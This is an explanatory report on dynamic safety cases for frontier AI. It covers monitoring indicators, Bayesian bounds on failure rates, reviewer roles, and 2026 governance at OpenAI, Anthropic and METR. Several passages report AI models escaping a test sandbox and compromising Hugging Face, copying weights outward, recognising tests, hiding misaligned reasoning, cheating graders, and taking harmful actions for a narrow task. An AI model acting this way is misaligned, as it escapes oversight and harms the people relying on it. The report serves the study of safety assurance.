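Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases* in their 2015 paper *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. Engineers using this approach identify the sources of uncertainty in a case, monitor them during operation, use the data to update their confidence in the affected claims, and respond. They therefore keep checking assumptions made during design. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines the idea with modular safety cases, which are divided into connected parts so that a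 change in one may not affect most of the others.

The early examples came from aviation. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, used an aircraft that taxis by itself to show how to use operational measurements to revise the risk assessment behind a safety case. In December 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a "Dynamic Safety Case Management System" for frontier AI, which would help developers keep their claims consistent with the system's current state. Lee and colleagues build on that proposal. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) outlines a framework for autonomous systems that combines mathematical proof during design, monitoring during operation and structured updates when the system changes. Developers can rarely prove much about a language model, so they would have to rely more on monitoring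 and updates.

### Linking claims to measurements

The procedure has five steps:

1. The author links each claim to its evidence, its assumptions and the version of the system it covers.
2. Where a claim could become false during use, the author attaches a *safety performance indicator*, which is a measured quantity with a threshold.
3. Staff or software compare the measurements with the threshold and report any breach.
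4. Someone traces which other claims depend on the affected one.
5. The developer re-tests the claim, restricts the system or withdraws it.

Safety performance indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, distinguish them from the ordinary performance indicators that companies use. A taxi company might track its average waiting time to see how well the service is doing. A safety performance indicator is tied to a specific claim in the safety case, and a breach means that the claim no longer holds.

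*Lagging* indicators count outcomes, such as accidents or the times a human driver had to intervene. *Leading* indicators, such as how often the vehicle is unsure what an object is, give earlier warning. A company that used only lagging indicators would have to wait for something to go wrong, but a leading indicator may turn out to have little connection with accidents. Herd and Heinemann therefore recommend using both.

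The demonstration uses a simulated car that has to detect traffic cones around roadworks. Before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. During the simulated drive, a monitor checks ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

If five of the ten frames are violations, simply adding all ten to the earlier counts would lower the success rate only to 95.5%, because the earlier results far outnumber them. Herd and Heinemann want a breach to have an immediate effect, so their rule moves some of the belief in the claim straight to disbelief. Belief then recovers slowly as clean frames accumulate. They acknowledge that this departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. It seems a sensible way to trigger an alarm, but the resulting figure can't be read as the probability that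 the claim is true.

The example also shows how much depends on the choice of indicator, since the detector could miss 40% of the cones in every frame without a single violation. The monitor can count missed cones only because the simulation records where every cone is. A car on a real road has no such record, so its engineers would need a substitute, such as how often the camera and radar disagree.

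A threshold that any fluctuation can trigger would soon exhaust the people who have to respond. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations. This rule suits a detector's error rate, but it would be a bad one for an event such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server, where one confirmed case should be enough to trigger a response.

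### Indicators for the seven-day claim

The seven-day claim has three sub-claims, and the author could give each an indicator.

| Sub-claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | The longest time to detect an imitation attack, which a separate team plants every month | 24 hours |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection | The longest time from an alert to a signed revision, in exercises and real emergencies | 5 days |
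| Staff take the system offline within one day of concluding that the top claim no longer holds | The longest time from that conclusion until the last server refuses requests, in unannounced rehearsals | 24 hours |

The first indicator uses imitation attacks because novel real attacks are rare. If the developer counted only real attacks, it might record no breach for years, either because there were no attacks or because monitoring had missed them.

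Suppose that in an October exercise staff take eight days to revise the safety case. Adding one day for detection and one for the shutdown could bring the total to ten days. The sub-claim about revision is then false, which leaves the seven-day claim above it unsupported, along with the claim about novel attacks and the top claim.

The diagram of the argument makes these upward connections easy to follow, but it does not show connections to other safety cases. The developer's safety case on biological weapons risks, for example, may rely on the same revision team but has a separate diagram. To find such links, the developer needs an index of shared teams, tests and assumptions that lists every claim depending on each. Tracing connections can also save work. The model's scores on vulnerability-finding exercises do not depend on how fast anyone revises a document, so nobody has to repeat those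 tests.

The developer could then add two people to the revision team and repeat the exercise. Meanwhile, it could restrict the system, perhaps by limiting access to known customers or turning off the model's ability to run programs. If neither measure makes the remaining risk acceptable, it has to withdraw the system. The claim about harm covers only seven days, so it would not support raising the threshold to eight, though that would be easier than any of these steps.

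When the revision team breaches its limit by being too slow, the same team has to deal with the breach. The shutdown sub-claim doesn't solve this, because its one-day limit starts only when staff conclude that the top claim no longer holds, and they may take a week to decide that. The developer should therefore choose a restriction in advance that takes effect as soon as a breach occurs. Shutting the whole system down after every late exercise would be safer still, but it would tempt staff to record times shorter than the real ones.

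### Updating a failure rate

Thresholds tell a developer when to act. To work out how far the evidence has shifted, an assessor can use Bayesian statistics.

Suppose a coding assistant has completed 3,000 independent runs without a failure. A *uniform prior* treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before the first run. After n clean runs, the probability that the true rate is above x is (1 − x)^(n + 1). To find the 95% upper bound, the assessor sets this to 5%:

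1. (1 − x)^3,001 = 0.05
2. x = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,001), which is about 0.1%

The answer is almost the same as the 3/n bound. Now suppose one of the 3,000 runs had failed. The probability that the rate is above x becomes

(1 − x)^3,001 + 3,001 × x × (1 − x)^3,000

and setting this to 5% gives a bound of about 0.16%. A single failure has raised the bound by more than half. The calculation treats all failures alike, so the assessor still has to ask whether the assistant misspelled a variable or deleted a database.

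The developer then releases a new version. The old runs still provide some evidence about it, since the two versions share most of their design, but less than runs of the new version would. One simple method, which statisticians call a *power prior*, is to give the old runs less weight. If the assessor gives them a tenth of their full weight, 3,000 clean runs count as 300, and the bound returns to about 1%. The new version would need 2,700 clean runs of its own to bring the bound back to 0.1%.

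No formula gives the figure of one tenth, and a weight of one half would lower the bound fivefold, to 0.2%. The assessor should therefore choose the weight before seeing how the new version performs, and show how the bound changes with other reasonable weights.

An old version's failures arguably deserve more weight than its successes. If the old version failed once in 3,000 runs and the assessor counts all those runs, including the failure, at a tenth of their weight, the upper bound on the new version's failure rate is about 1.1%. If the failure keeps its full weight, the bound is about 1.6%. The higher figure seems wiser unless the developer has shown that it removed the cause of the failure. Similarly, an old model's low score on a hacking test is weak evidence of what its successor can do, but if the old model had the skill, the successor probably has it too.

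### Guarding against optimistic priors

The uniform prior is fairly pessimistic. Before any testing, it implies only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Engineers who have good reasons to trust a design may want a more favourable prior, but they can easily choose one that assumes much more than they know.

Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. An analyst could turn this into a full prior by fitting a smooth curve that is highest at zero and falls steadily. With a standard choice, the Beta distribution with a first parameter of 1, the chance that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 is only about one in ten billion. The engineers never claimed to be that sure, and their remaining 10% might include the possibility that they have misunderstood the system completely.

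*Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from software reliability research, avoids this mistake. The assessor states only the beliefs that the engineers can defend, then uses the prior that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion among all those consistent with these beliefs.

Here, the claim is that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that the engineers' belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but the system has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. After 3,000 clean runs:

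1. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 0.9999^3,000 chance of a clean record, or about 74%.
2. A system that fails just over once in 1,000 runs has a chance of about 5%.
3. Confidence in the claim is (0.9 × 0.74) / (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 99.3%.

The tests have reduced the doubt from 10% to about 0.7%, which is useful but still very far from one in ten billion. If the engineers had been only 50% sure at the start, the same tests would have raised their confidence to about 94%. The method prevents the analyst from adding unwarranted confidence, but it cannot correct for engineers who were too confident to begin with.

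It also gives extremely pessimistic results after a failure. The most pessimistic prior would then place the engineers' 90% confidence on a failure rate of exactly zero. The failure rules out that rate, so no confidence in the claim would remain. To get a useful answer, the engineers have to defend a further belief, such as a lower bound on the failure rate that a system of this kind could plausibly achieve.

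### Which evidence carries over

Before weighing old evidence, the assessor has to ask whether it still bears on the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example about a *test oracle*, the means by which testers judge whether a system has passed. The developers have checked the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of their system, but when a critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then, it turns out that they have, slightly. The earlier checks don't show that the oracle can judge the changed requirements, because an oracle that couldn't would have done just as well on the previous version.

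The evidence is equally likely whether or not the oracle is sound, so its weight is zero by Good's measure. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the old checks are worthless here unless someone can show which requirements stayed the same and that the oracle handles them separately. AI developers face this problem when they use one model to grade another. If a new version cheats in a new way, the grader's good record with the previous version gives little reason to expect that it will detect the cheating.

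Evidence that is not about the model usually carries over better to a new version. Non-experts' scores on hacking exercises done without AI help do not depend on the model version, though they may change as people become more skilled. A shutdown rehearsal still counts as evidence if the servers and staff are much the same.

A developer can also rerun some of the old tests on the new version. If 200 of them give the same results as before, that is good evidence that ordinary behaviour has not changed much. But if a new fault makes the system fail once in every 1,000 runs on average, there is an 82% chance that 200 runs would miss it.

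The problem is worse for systems that keep learning in use, whether through further training or by storing memories of earlier work. Imagine a system that updates itself every night and completes 100 clean runs every day. The assessor decides that each update removes 10% of the weight of all earlier evidence. The total weight W stops growing when the new runs only replace what the update removes:

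W = 0.9 × W + 100, so W = 1,000

The 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate will stay near 0.3% however long the system runs without a failure. If each update halved the weight of earlier runs, the weighted total would level off at 200 runs and the bound at about 1.5%. A developer that needs a smaller upper bound has to update the system less often, test each update more heavily before using it, or limit what an update can change.

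### What monitoring cannot notice

Gohar and colleagues point out that frameworks for continuous assurance need someone to specify the triggers in advance and do not handle changes of context. A hospital might start using a coding assistant to maintain its patient records. The developer's logs would contain ordinary requests for database help, and no indicator would register that a mistake could now injure someone. Similarly, if a criminal group learns to get better results from a model whose weights it has downloaded, the developer's servers record nothing. The re-evaluation conditions on a Defeater Card have the same limit, because someone has to watch for the event the card describes.

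Developers can also check whether their indicators are good enough. Herd and Heinemann describe work by Ratiu and colleagues on "meta-SPIs", which do this. An AI developer could use a simple version by counting the serious problems it first heard about from customers, journalists or outside researchers, since its own indicators missed these problems or caught them too late.

It also helps to let evidence expire. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty about a claim when no fresh evidence arrives, so that a good result from two years ago does not support the claim indefinitely. Fixed review dates serve the same purpose without any mathematics. At each review, someone who does not run the monitoring could ask what has changed among the users, the attackers and the services that depend on the system.

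A limited release can reveal which indicators are missing while relatively few people are exposed. In July 2026, OpenAI described finding problems during a limited, monitored deployment of a new model. It paused access, created new evaluations from what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. The company accepted that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. Limited releases mostly reveal common problems, though. If one user in a million would find a way to cause serious harm, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 99% chance of including no such person.

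### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the incident, might have critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

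OpenAI had not yet published its guidelines on safety cases for training, so a reader has to reconstruct the argument that the evidence overturned. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools. A safety case for this arrangement would have needed a side-claim that the unmonitored work carried little risk, and that claim would have been very hard to defend after July. OpenAI did not say whether the models in the incident were among those it had left unmonitored. The escape may have revealed more about weak isolation than about weak monitoring, and the company strengthened both.

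OpenAI's response roughly followed the order a dynamic safety case would prescribe. It first imposed a broad restriction, pausing research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then examined each kind of work separately. Some resumed under new controls, some required further changes, and a significant amount was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

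OpenAI's new rules would be fairly easy to turn into indicators. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An auditor could measure what share of runs have monitoring and how often staff meet each time limit.

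Pausing by default is sensible, because the people running an experiment will usually want it to continue. But the first time limit has the same weakness as the historical figure in the seven-day example, because it starts only at detection. If the two periods run consecutively, a model could continue for an hour after the system first detects a problem, which is a long time for a capable agent with network access.

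OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's work adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the model for that work. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). These costs give a developer a reason to monitor only the work it considers most dangerous, so the argument for leaving the rest unmonitored deserves particular scrutiny.

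OpenAI also began rewriting its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical. Anthropic had taken a different position a few days before OpenAI's announcement, saying it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Because that claim depends on the safeguards being followed, Anthropic needs continuing evidence that staff follow them. A configuration error led to Anthropic's own cyber incidents, so a useful indicator would be how often a check just before a test finds an internet connection that should not be there.

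## Reviewing the case and deciding whether to proceed

In August 2026, Anthropic both wrote the argument that it would not need to pause and decided whether to rely on it. A developer can hardly avoid doing both, but it can give the two tasks to different people and ask outsiders to check the work.

### Separating the roles

The *author* builds the argument and responds to objections. A *challenger* looks for defeaters. The *risk owner* decides whether to proceed, accepts any remaining doubts and is accountable for the result. An *outside reviewer*, who does not work for the developer, judges whether the argument supports its conclusion and whether the challenger searched properly.

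Small companies will sometimes have to combine these roles, but this is risky. An author who is also the risk owner can accept a doubt to avoid rewriting the argument. A challenger who reports to the author may prefer to raise doubts that are easy to answer.

An outside reviewer who suggests improvements can also gradually become a co-author, and will then find it harder to criticise the result. METR handled this problem well in 2026. When Anthropic revised a report during a review, METR published one review of the original and another that took account of the changes, with an appendix on how the two differed. Readers could see how METR had judged the argument before the revision.

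### A procedure for the reviewer

Suppose the developer in the seven-day example wants to open its coding assistant to the public and gives an outside reviewer two weeks to review the safety case. The table lists the checks the reviewer might make, in order, and what they might find.

| Check | Possible finding |
|---|---|
| Does the top claim cover the decision? | The case covers registered businesses only |
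| Are the side-claims true? | "No delay" between activities fails at weekends, when nobody can sign the revised case |
| Which evidence is weakest, and how much depends on it? | The detection times come from six imitation attacks, all designed by one person |
| Which defeaters are still open, and do the answers to the others hold up? | The author dismissed a doubt about copies on customers' machines by citing a contract that older customers never signed |
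| Who accepted the residual doubts? | The head of sales accepted the risk of late detection |
| What would change the decision? | Nobody has written this down |

The reviewer should check the scope first, because a mismatch can end the review early. The reviewer should also compare the wording of the top claim with the previous version, since an author can keep a claim true by weakening it.

Two weeks is not enough to check every piece of evidence. The reviewer can ask how much the conclusion would weaken if each piece were worthless, and spend most of the time on the pieces that would weaken it most. For the seven-day claim, this is probably the evidence about detection. The original records, such as the times when each imitation attack began and when staff raised the alarm, are worth checking because a summary may leave out attacks that the team decided not to count.

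Open defeaters (unresolved doubts about the case) are easy to find, so dismissed ones may need more attention. Suppose the author has dismissed 40 doubts, eight of them for bad reasons. A reviewer who examines ten at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the eight. Finding one would justify examining the rest. The reviewer can also ask whoever raised each doubt whether the answer satisfied them. This takes a few minutes and little technical knowledge.

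The last check works best if the risk owner completes it before seeing the verdict. For example, she might write that she would refuse to open the service if any imitation attack went unnoticed for two days. Writing this down first makes such a result harder to explain away. A later version of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change the company's assessment.

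A reviewer should judge the conclusion and the argument separately, because the assistant may well be safe enough for the public even if the case doesn't show it. The risk owner could then keep the service limited to businesses while the author repairs the argument, or open it to the public with conditions. A condition such as "improve weekend cover" needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it, and the permission should lapse if that person misses the deadline.

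### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines divide the work similarly. Before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, a team should complete a structured safety argument, which may fall short of the full safety case OpenAI aspires to. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure.

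The training team's argument has to cover three areas:

- *Alignment training.* The team reviews its data and graders, and uses AI agents to find and repair exercises in which a model could score well by cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- *Containment.* Staff strengthen the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model works, and the research infrastructure around it. They keep attacking both to find weaknesses, and store records of the model's activity so that nobody can alter them.
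- *Monitoring.* The monitoring system should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Someone else then looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the argument next, and each can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the argument, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

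The dissent report is probably the most valuable part. The dissenter has to assess the risk independently, so the leaders receive two assessments and can ask why they differ. The report would work best if the head of safety chose the dissenter, since a training team might choose someone inclined to agree with it.

Giving each leader a veto is much stricter than taking a majority vote. Suppose each of three leaders would recognise a dangerous run half the time. If they judge independently, at least one would veto it 87.5% of the time, while a majority would oppose it only 50% of the time. The advantage shrinks if they all read the same summary, or if two of them wait to hear what the chief scientist thinks. Recording each decision before the meeting would help keep their judgements independent. Vetoes also stop more safe runs, which OpenAI seems willing to accept.

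According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the leaders responsible for a training run are accountable for the safety argument and the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take the argument seriously, but also to call a serious incident minor. The rules on investigations should make such mislabelling harder, because staff can request the original records and samples from the misaligned model, and OpenAI is supposed to publish its findings and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

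Under the guidelines, teams should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including any data it generated and any grading it did. If a misaligned model graded a newer model's training exercises, the newer model's safety case may need revision even if nothing went wrong in its own training run.

OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice in September and expected to change them. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's layers of protection from research to public release. A reviewer would still need to know which claim each layer supports and how confident OpenAI is that the layers would not all fail together.

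Challengers also need to believe that they can disagree safely. In their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their recent dismissals from OpenAI had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), but they wrote that they had acted within its norms.

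### Anthropic's first reports

Anthropic calls its documents risk reports rather than safety cases. Each presents an argument that the risk is at a stated level, and deciding whether that level is acceptable is a separate step.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of deployed models acting autonomously in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for possible obligations under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an external one. Both METR and Anthropic's internal stress-testing team saw all the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and could comment on whether withholding them was appropriate. Anthropic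 edited the report after the reviews (Anthropic, 2025).

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. A reviewer should examine such an extension closely, because the author has no test results from those models.

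In February 2026, Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6, planning to publish it shortly after the model's launch. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and found the evidence generally clear. It disagreed mainly about how much the alignment assessment could detect. The model might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so the assessment could have missed more. METR also considered several subclaims weak without further analysis and experiments. It recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that the model might disguise.

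METR also said that it was more confident because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident. This was sensible evidence to use in March, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR's review therefore supports the conclusion about risk more strongly than it supports the decision to launch. A developer that wants a review to inform a launch needs the reviewer to finish before the launch.

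In April, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for previous models, and said that it would have to improve its protections faster to keep risks low.

### Disagreement over automated research

METR objected more strongly to a section on the catastrophic risk from models automating AI research and development in Anthropic's broader February 2026 Risk Report. The section relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and cites METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

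The argument is missing a branch on how dangerous it might be for Claude to make an existing research team much faster. Even very good evidence that Claude could not replace the team would not answer that question. METR had already taken the changes it expected into account when it wrote its review, so those changes had not removed the problem.

Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research in the August report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports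 Anthropic's view that Claude had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. A threshold is not much use as an early warning if the developer and a well-informed reviewer can't agree on whether it has been crossed.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, while the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help these people but concludes that the models do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, since a threshold that a fairly harmless model can cross is a poor one. But a reader who compared only the verdicts would not notice that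 the threshold had changed.

### The August argument about misalignment

Anthropic's August report is fairly easy to review because it presents its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report covers models that Anthropic uses only internally, including "Model 2", which is more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic did not plan to release.

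Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment that it knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind:

expected harm = probability that it exists × harm if it does × fraction of that harm left after safeguards

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. The last fraction is particularly easy to underestimate. Suppose there is a 2% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, and safeguards usually leave 30% of the harm from misbehaving models. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6% of what it would be with certain misalignment and no safeguards. But the safeguards would probably be working badly if a model were misaligned in most situations and nobody had noticed. If they left 90% of the harm, the result would be 1.8%,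 three times as much. Mowshowitz makes this objection, without the numbers, to Anthropic's claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate such harm.

The table lists some of the main doubts about the argument and what has become of them.

| Doubt | Anthropic's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models may be better at acting covertly than they appear | In tests, they were poor at hiding their reasoning and actions | Open; Anthropic lists it as a limitation |
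| Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | This only partly undermines the alignment assessment | Open; listed as a limitation |
| Misalignment in rare contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected | Mostly experience with its models | Open; listed as a limitation |
| Abilities or tendencies may change suddenly in larger models | The report assesses only current models | Listed as a limitation, and partly avoided by narrowing the claim |
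| A model may copy itself to outside servers | Staff would probably detect this and limit the harm | Answered, but Mowshowitz finds the answer unconvincing |
| A model may cause great harm as a side effect of pursuing a task | The threat model concentrates on deliberate harm | Largely left out |

The doubt about covert abilities matters most because several other claims depend on those abilities being weak, as Anthropic acknowledges. If models could hide their reasoning and actions well, the alignment assessment and the monitoring would both be weaker evidence than they appear.

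The summer's cyber incidents make the doubt about side effects hard to dismiss. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Mowshowitz also asks how confident Anthropic can be that its monitoring would detect something worse, when it discovered the first incidents only in a retrospective search after events at OpenAI.

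Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and later said that this reflected greater uncertainty after the incidents. Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating but complains that Anthropic sometimes concedes an objection without changing the relevant conclusion. Under Assurance 2.0, an open doubt would leave the top claim unsupported until someone had assessed its risk and accepted it. Listing a doubt as a limitation is honest, but it does not identify who accepted the risk.

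Claude also reviewed the assessment, and Anthropic published Claude's comments. One concern was that the company might be training models towards the measures it uses to judge them. Claude's review is a useful additional check, but Claude has a conflict of interest because the report is about Claude models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, had the authority to request an external review but had not done so by the time the report came out.

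According to Mowshowitz, in November Anthropic presented its alignment risk assessment for Mythos 5.2 as a set of changes to the earlier one. This saves a lot of rereading if someone first checks that the earlier argument still holds for the new model.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's closest equivalent is its safety case on scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. That case lists doubts better than it answers them, as the outside reviewers' counter-examples showed.

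Google also took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot exercise in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents that these companies use internally. METR made its own assessment for this report, whereas in its reviews of Anthropic it started from the company's argument. Starting from scratch makes it easier to notice a threat that the developer left out, but it takes more work and requires access to much more information.

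### Whether outside reviewers are independent

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff for this and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

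This is a serious objection, and disclosing the ties doesn't remove them. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times, most clearly about the early warning threshold, and it could do so partly because it had seen so much internal data. A reviewer with no ties to the industry and no access might have had little to say. METR's disagreements so far have been about the arguments and thresholds, and it has accepted Anthropic's ratings of the overall risk. It may have accepted them because they were right, or because it was reluctant to challenge the conclusions that matter most.

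The publication terms are easier to check than people's loyalties, and Anthropic's have varied:

- For the October review of the misalignment section, Anthropic could redact anything or veto publication.
- For the November review of automated research, it could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing.
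- For the summary of METR's tests of Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's system card, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR worked under an unpaid agreement.

The November terms for automated research are the most useful to readers because they let readers tell when something important is missing. If a company can veto harsh reviews, their absence is weak evidence that its reports are good, so even the published reviews are less informative. Anthropic did not use its veto in October.

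Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across the set that its first search for cyber incidents had missed.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Companies that develop frontier models and have yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of those assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report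 serious dangers.

A developer could do all this without writing a safety case. It sets its own risk thresholds, and it can summarise test results without explaining why they show that the risk is acceptable. The act does not require it to appoint someone to challenge its reasoning, publish the doubts it dismissed or obtain an outside reviewer's agreement before release.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. They must justify in detail why these risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how they decided to proceed.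 They must also assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, managing and checking the risks.

The Code generally expects independent evaluators to test the model, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. But evaluators who test a model don't have to review the developer's reasoning, so a false side-claim could go unnoticed even if every test is excellent. The AI Office can question the justification, but the public may see only a summary of it.

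OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover both sets of rules. The framework applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might circumvent oversight. A training run for a model that OpenAI has not yet deployed could therefore fall outside the framework. OpenAI's September guidelines do apply to such runs, but the company wrote them itself and can change them.

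## How safety cases go wrong, and whether they improve safety

A safety case can pass every stage of approval while the system it covers is dangerous. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The people responsible for the Nimrod fleet's safety case, finished the year before, had rated the hazard that destroyed the aircraft as "Tolerable".

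### The Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had reached a very hot pipe low in the fuselage, in a compartment with no crew access or automatic fire suppression. The fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling. Manufacturers had created the danger in stages, fitting the hot pipe in about 1969, adding to it in about 1979 and installing permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989.

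Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005, and the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticises all of them. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard, H73, had both labels, so the two groups overlap. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

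The customer, the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod, did not read BAE's reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to be the independent adviser, but it signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment was much newer than the aircraft and the RAF began to use the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s. Many of the safe flights therefore took place in easier conditions. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

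### What a reviewer could have noticed

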